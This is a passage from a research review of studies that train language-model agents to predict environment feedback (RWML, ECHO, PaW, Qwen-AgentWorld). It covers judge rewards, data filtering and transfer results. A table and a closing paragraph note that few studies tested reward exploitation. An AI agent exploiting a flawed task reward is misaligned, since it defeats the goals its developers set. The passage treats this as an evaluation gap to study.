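A language-model judge caused similar trouble in RWML. When the judge gave partial credit, the trained agent solved 3.6% of ALFWorld tasks, fewer than before training. When the judge could only accept or reject, the agent solved 14.5%, compared with 32.6% with the embedding.

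Comparing embeddings can also miss important errors. In an example from the RWML paper, the task is to put a knife on a side table, and the trained model predicts that a countertop will hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop has forks, a spoon, bottles and two butter knives, but no knife. The two descriptions are broadly alike, but the prediction is wrong about the knife, the object the task requires. Li and colleagues warn that another measure of similar meaning can stay high even when a prediction is functionally wrong.

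To see how much this affected RWML, its developers hired two people to judge predictions without knowing which model had written them. The judges accepted a prediction only if it contained everything critical to the task. By this standard, accuracy on ALFWorld rose from 11% to 67%, so most of the improvement measured with the embedding, from 17% to 76%, was real.

Bad data can do as much damage as a bad reward. In the attempts that RWML collected on ALFWorld, 43% of the 7-billion-parameter model's actions were invalid, and the environment's reply to an invalid action is easy to predict. The full method removes most of the easy examples, and keeping them reduced ALFWorld success to 2.9%. With scripted attempts that contained no invalid actions, keeping the easy examples lowered success by only a few points. ECHO's reward-free experiment needed a similar filter on unfamiliar tasks, where the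 agent kept producing malformed commands and would otherwise have learned mainly to predict its own errors.

Long observations cause another problem because most of the text may stay the same after an action. A click can change only a few elements of a web page thousands of tokens long, so a model can get nearly every token right by copying the old page. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that predict only what changes. In an earlier training stage, *Qwen-AgentWorld* similarly ignored most turns in which a tool merely repeats its input.

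### What the studies measured besides task success

All six studies measured task success, and most tested transfer in some way. They tested much less for narrowing or reward exploitation.

| Study | Narrowing | Environment fitting | Reward exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Experience | No | New rooms | No |
| From Word to World (RL experiment) | No | No | No |
| RWML | No | New rooms, another simulated customer | Prediction reward only |
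| Qwen-AgentWorld | No | Benchmarks outside the training domains | Prediction reward only |
| ECHO | Pass@5 | New tasks, another agent program | No |
| PaW | No | New sets of search questions | No |

The only evidence on narrowing comes from ECHO's Pass@5 results, which measure how many of 89 tasks the agent solves within five attempts. GRPO alone raised this number from 4 to 8 for the 8B model, from 11 to 16 after expert SFT, and from 11 to 12 for the 14B model, so plain RL caused no visible narrowing for prediction to prevent. ECHO solved 12, 16 and 17 tasks respectively, more than GRPO alone in two of the three cases. However, five attempts are too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions.

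The evidence from outside grid worlds is more encouraging than SPA's failed transfer from Sokoban to FrozenLake. *Qwen-AgentWorld* ran one prediction stage on terminal data alone. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model's predictions improved by 14.2 points for terminals, 11.8 for search engines, 11.5 for software repositories and 5.0 for other tools. These environments all return text about files, errors and documents, whereas the two grid games share little beyond their format. PaW's gains on search questions were small, but they also carried over to question sets not used in training. With GRPO and the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 1.0 point on the two question sets used in training and by an average of 0.9 on five others.

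No study tested whether prediction makes an agent better at exploiting a flawed task reward, and none compared the credit given to individual actions with the result of replaying them. PaW offers indirect evidence about credit because Lu and colleagues also combined it with GiGPO, which already compares actions taken from the same state. If prediction helped only by making up for crude credit assignment, it should add much less to GiGPO than to GRPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, prediction added 2.8 points to GiGPO and 7.9 to GRPO, which fits this explanation, though GiGPO's score of 87.6% also left less room for improvement. On WebShop, prediction added 9.1 points to GiGPO and 8.0 to GRPO, so it must have contributed something there that step-level credit did not.
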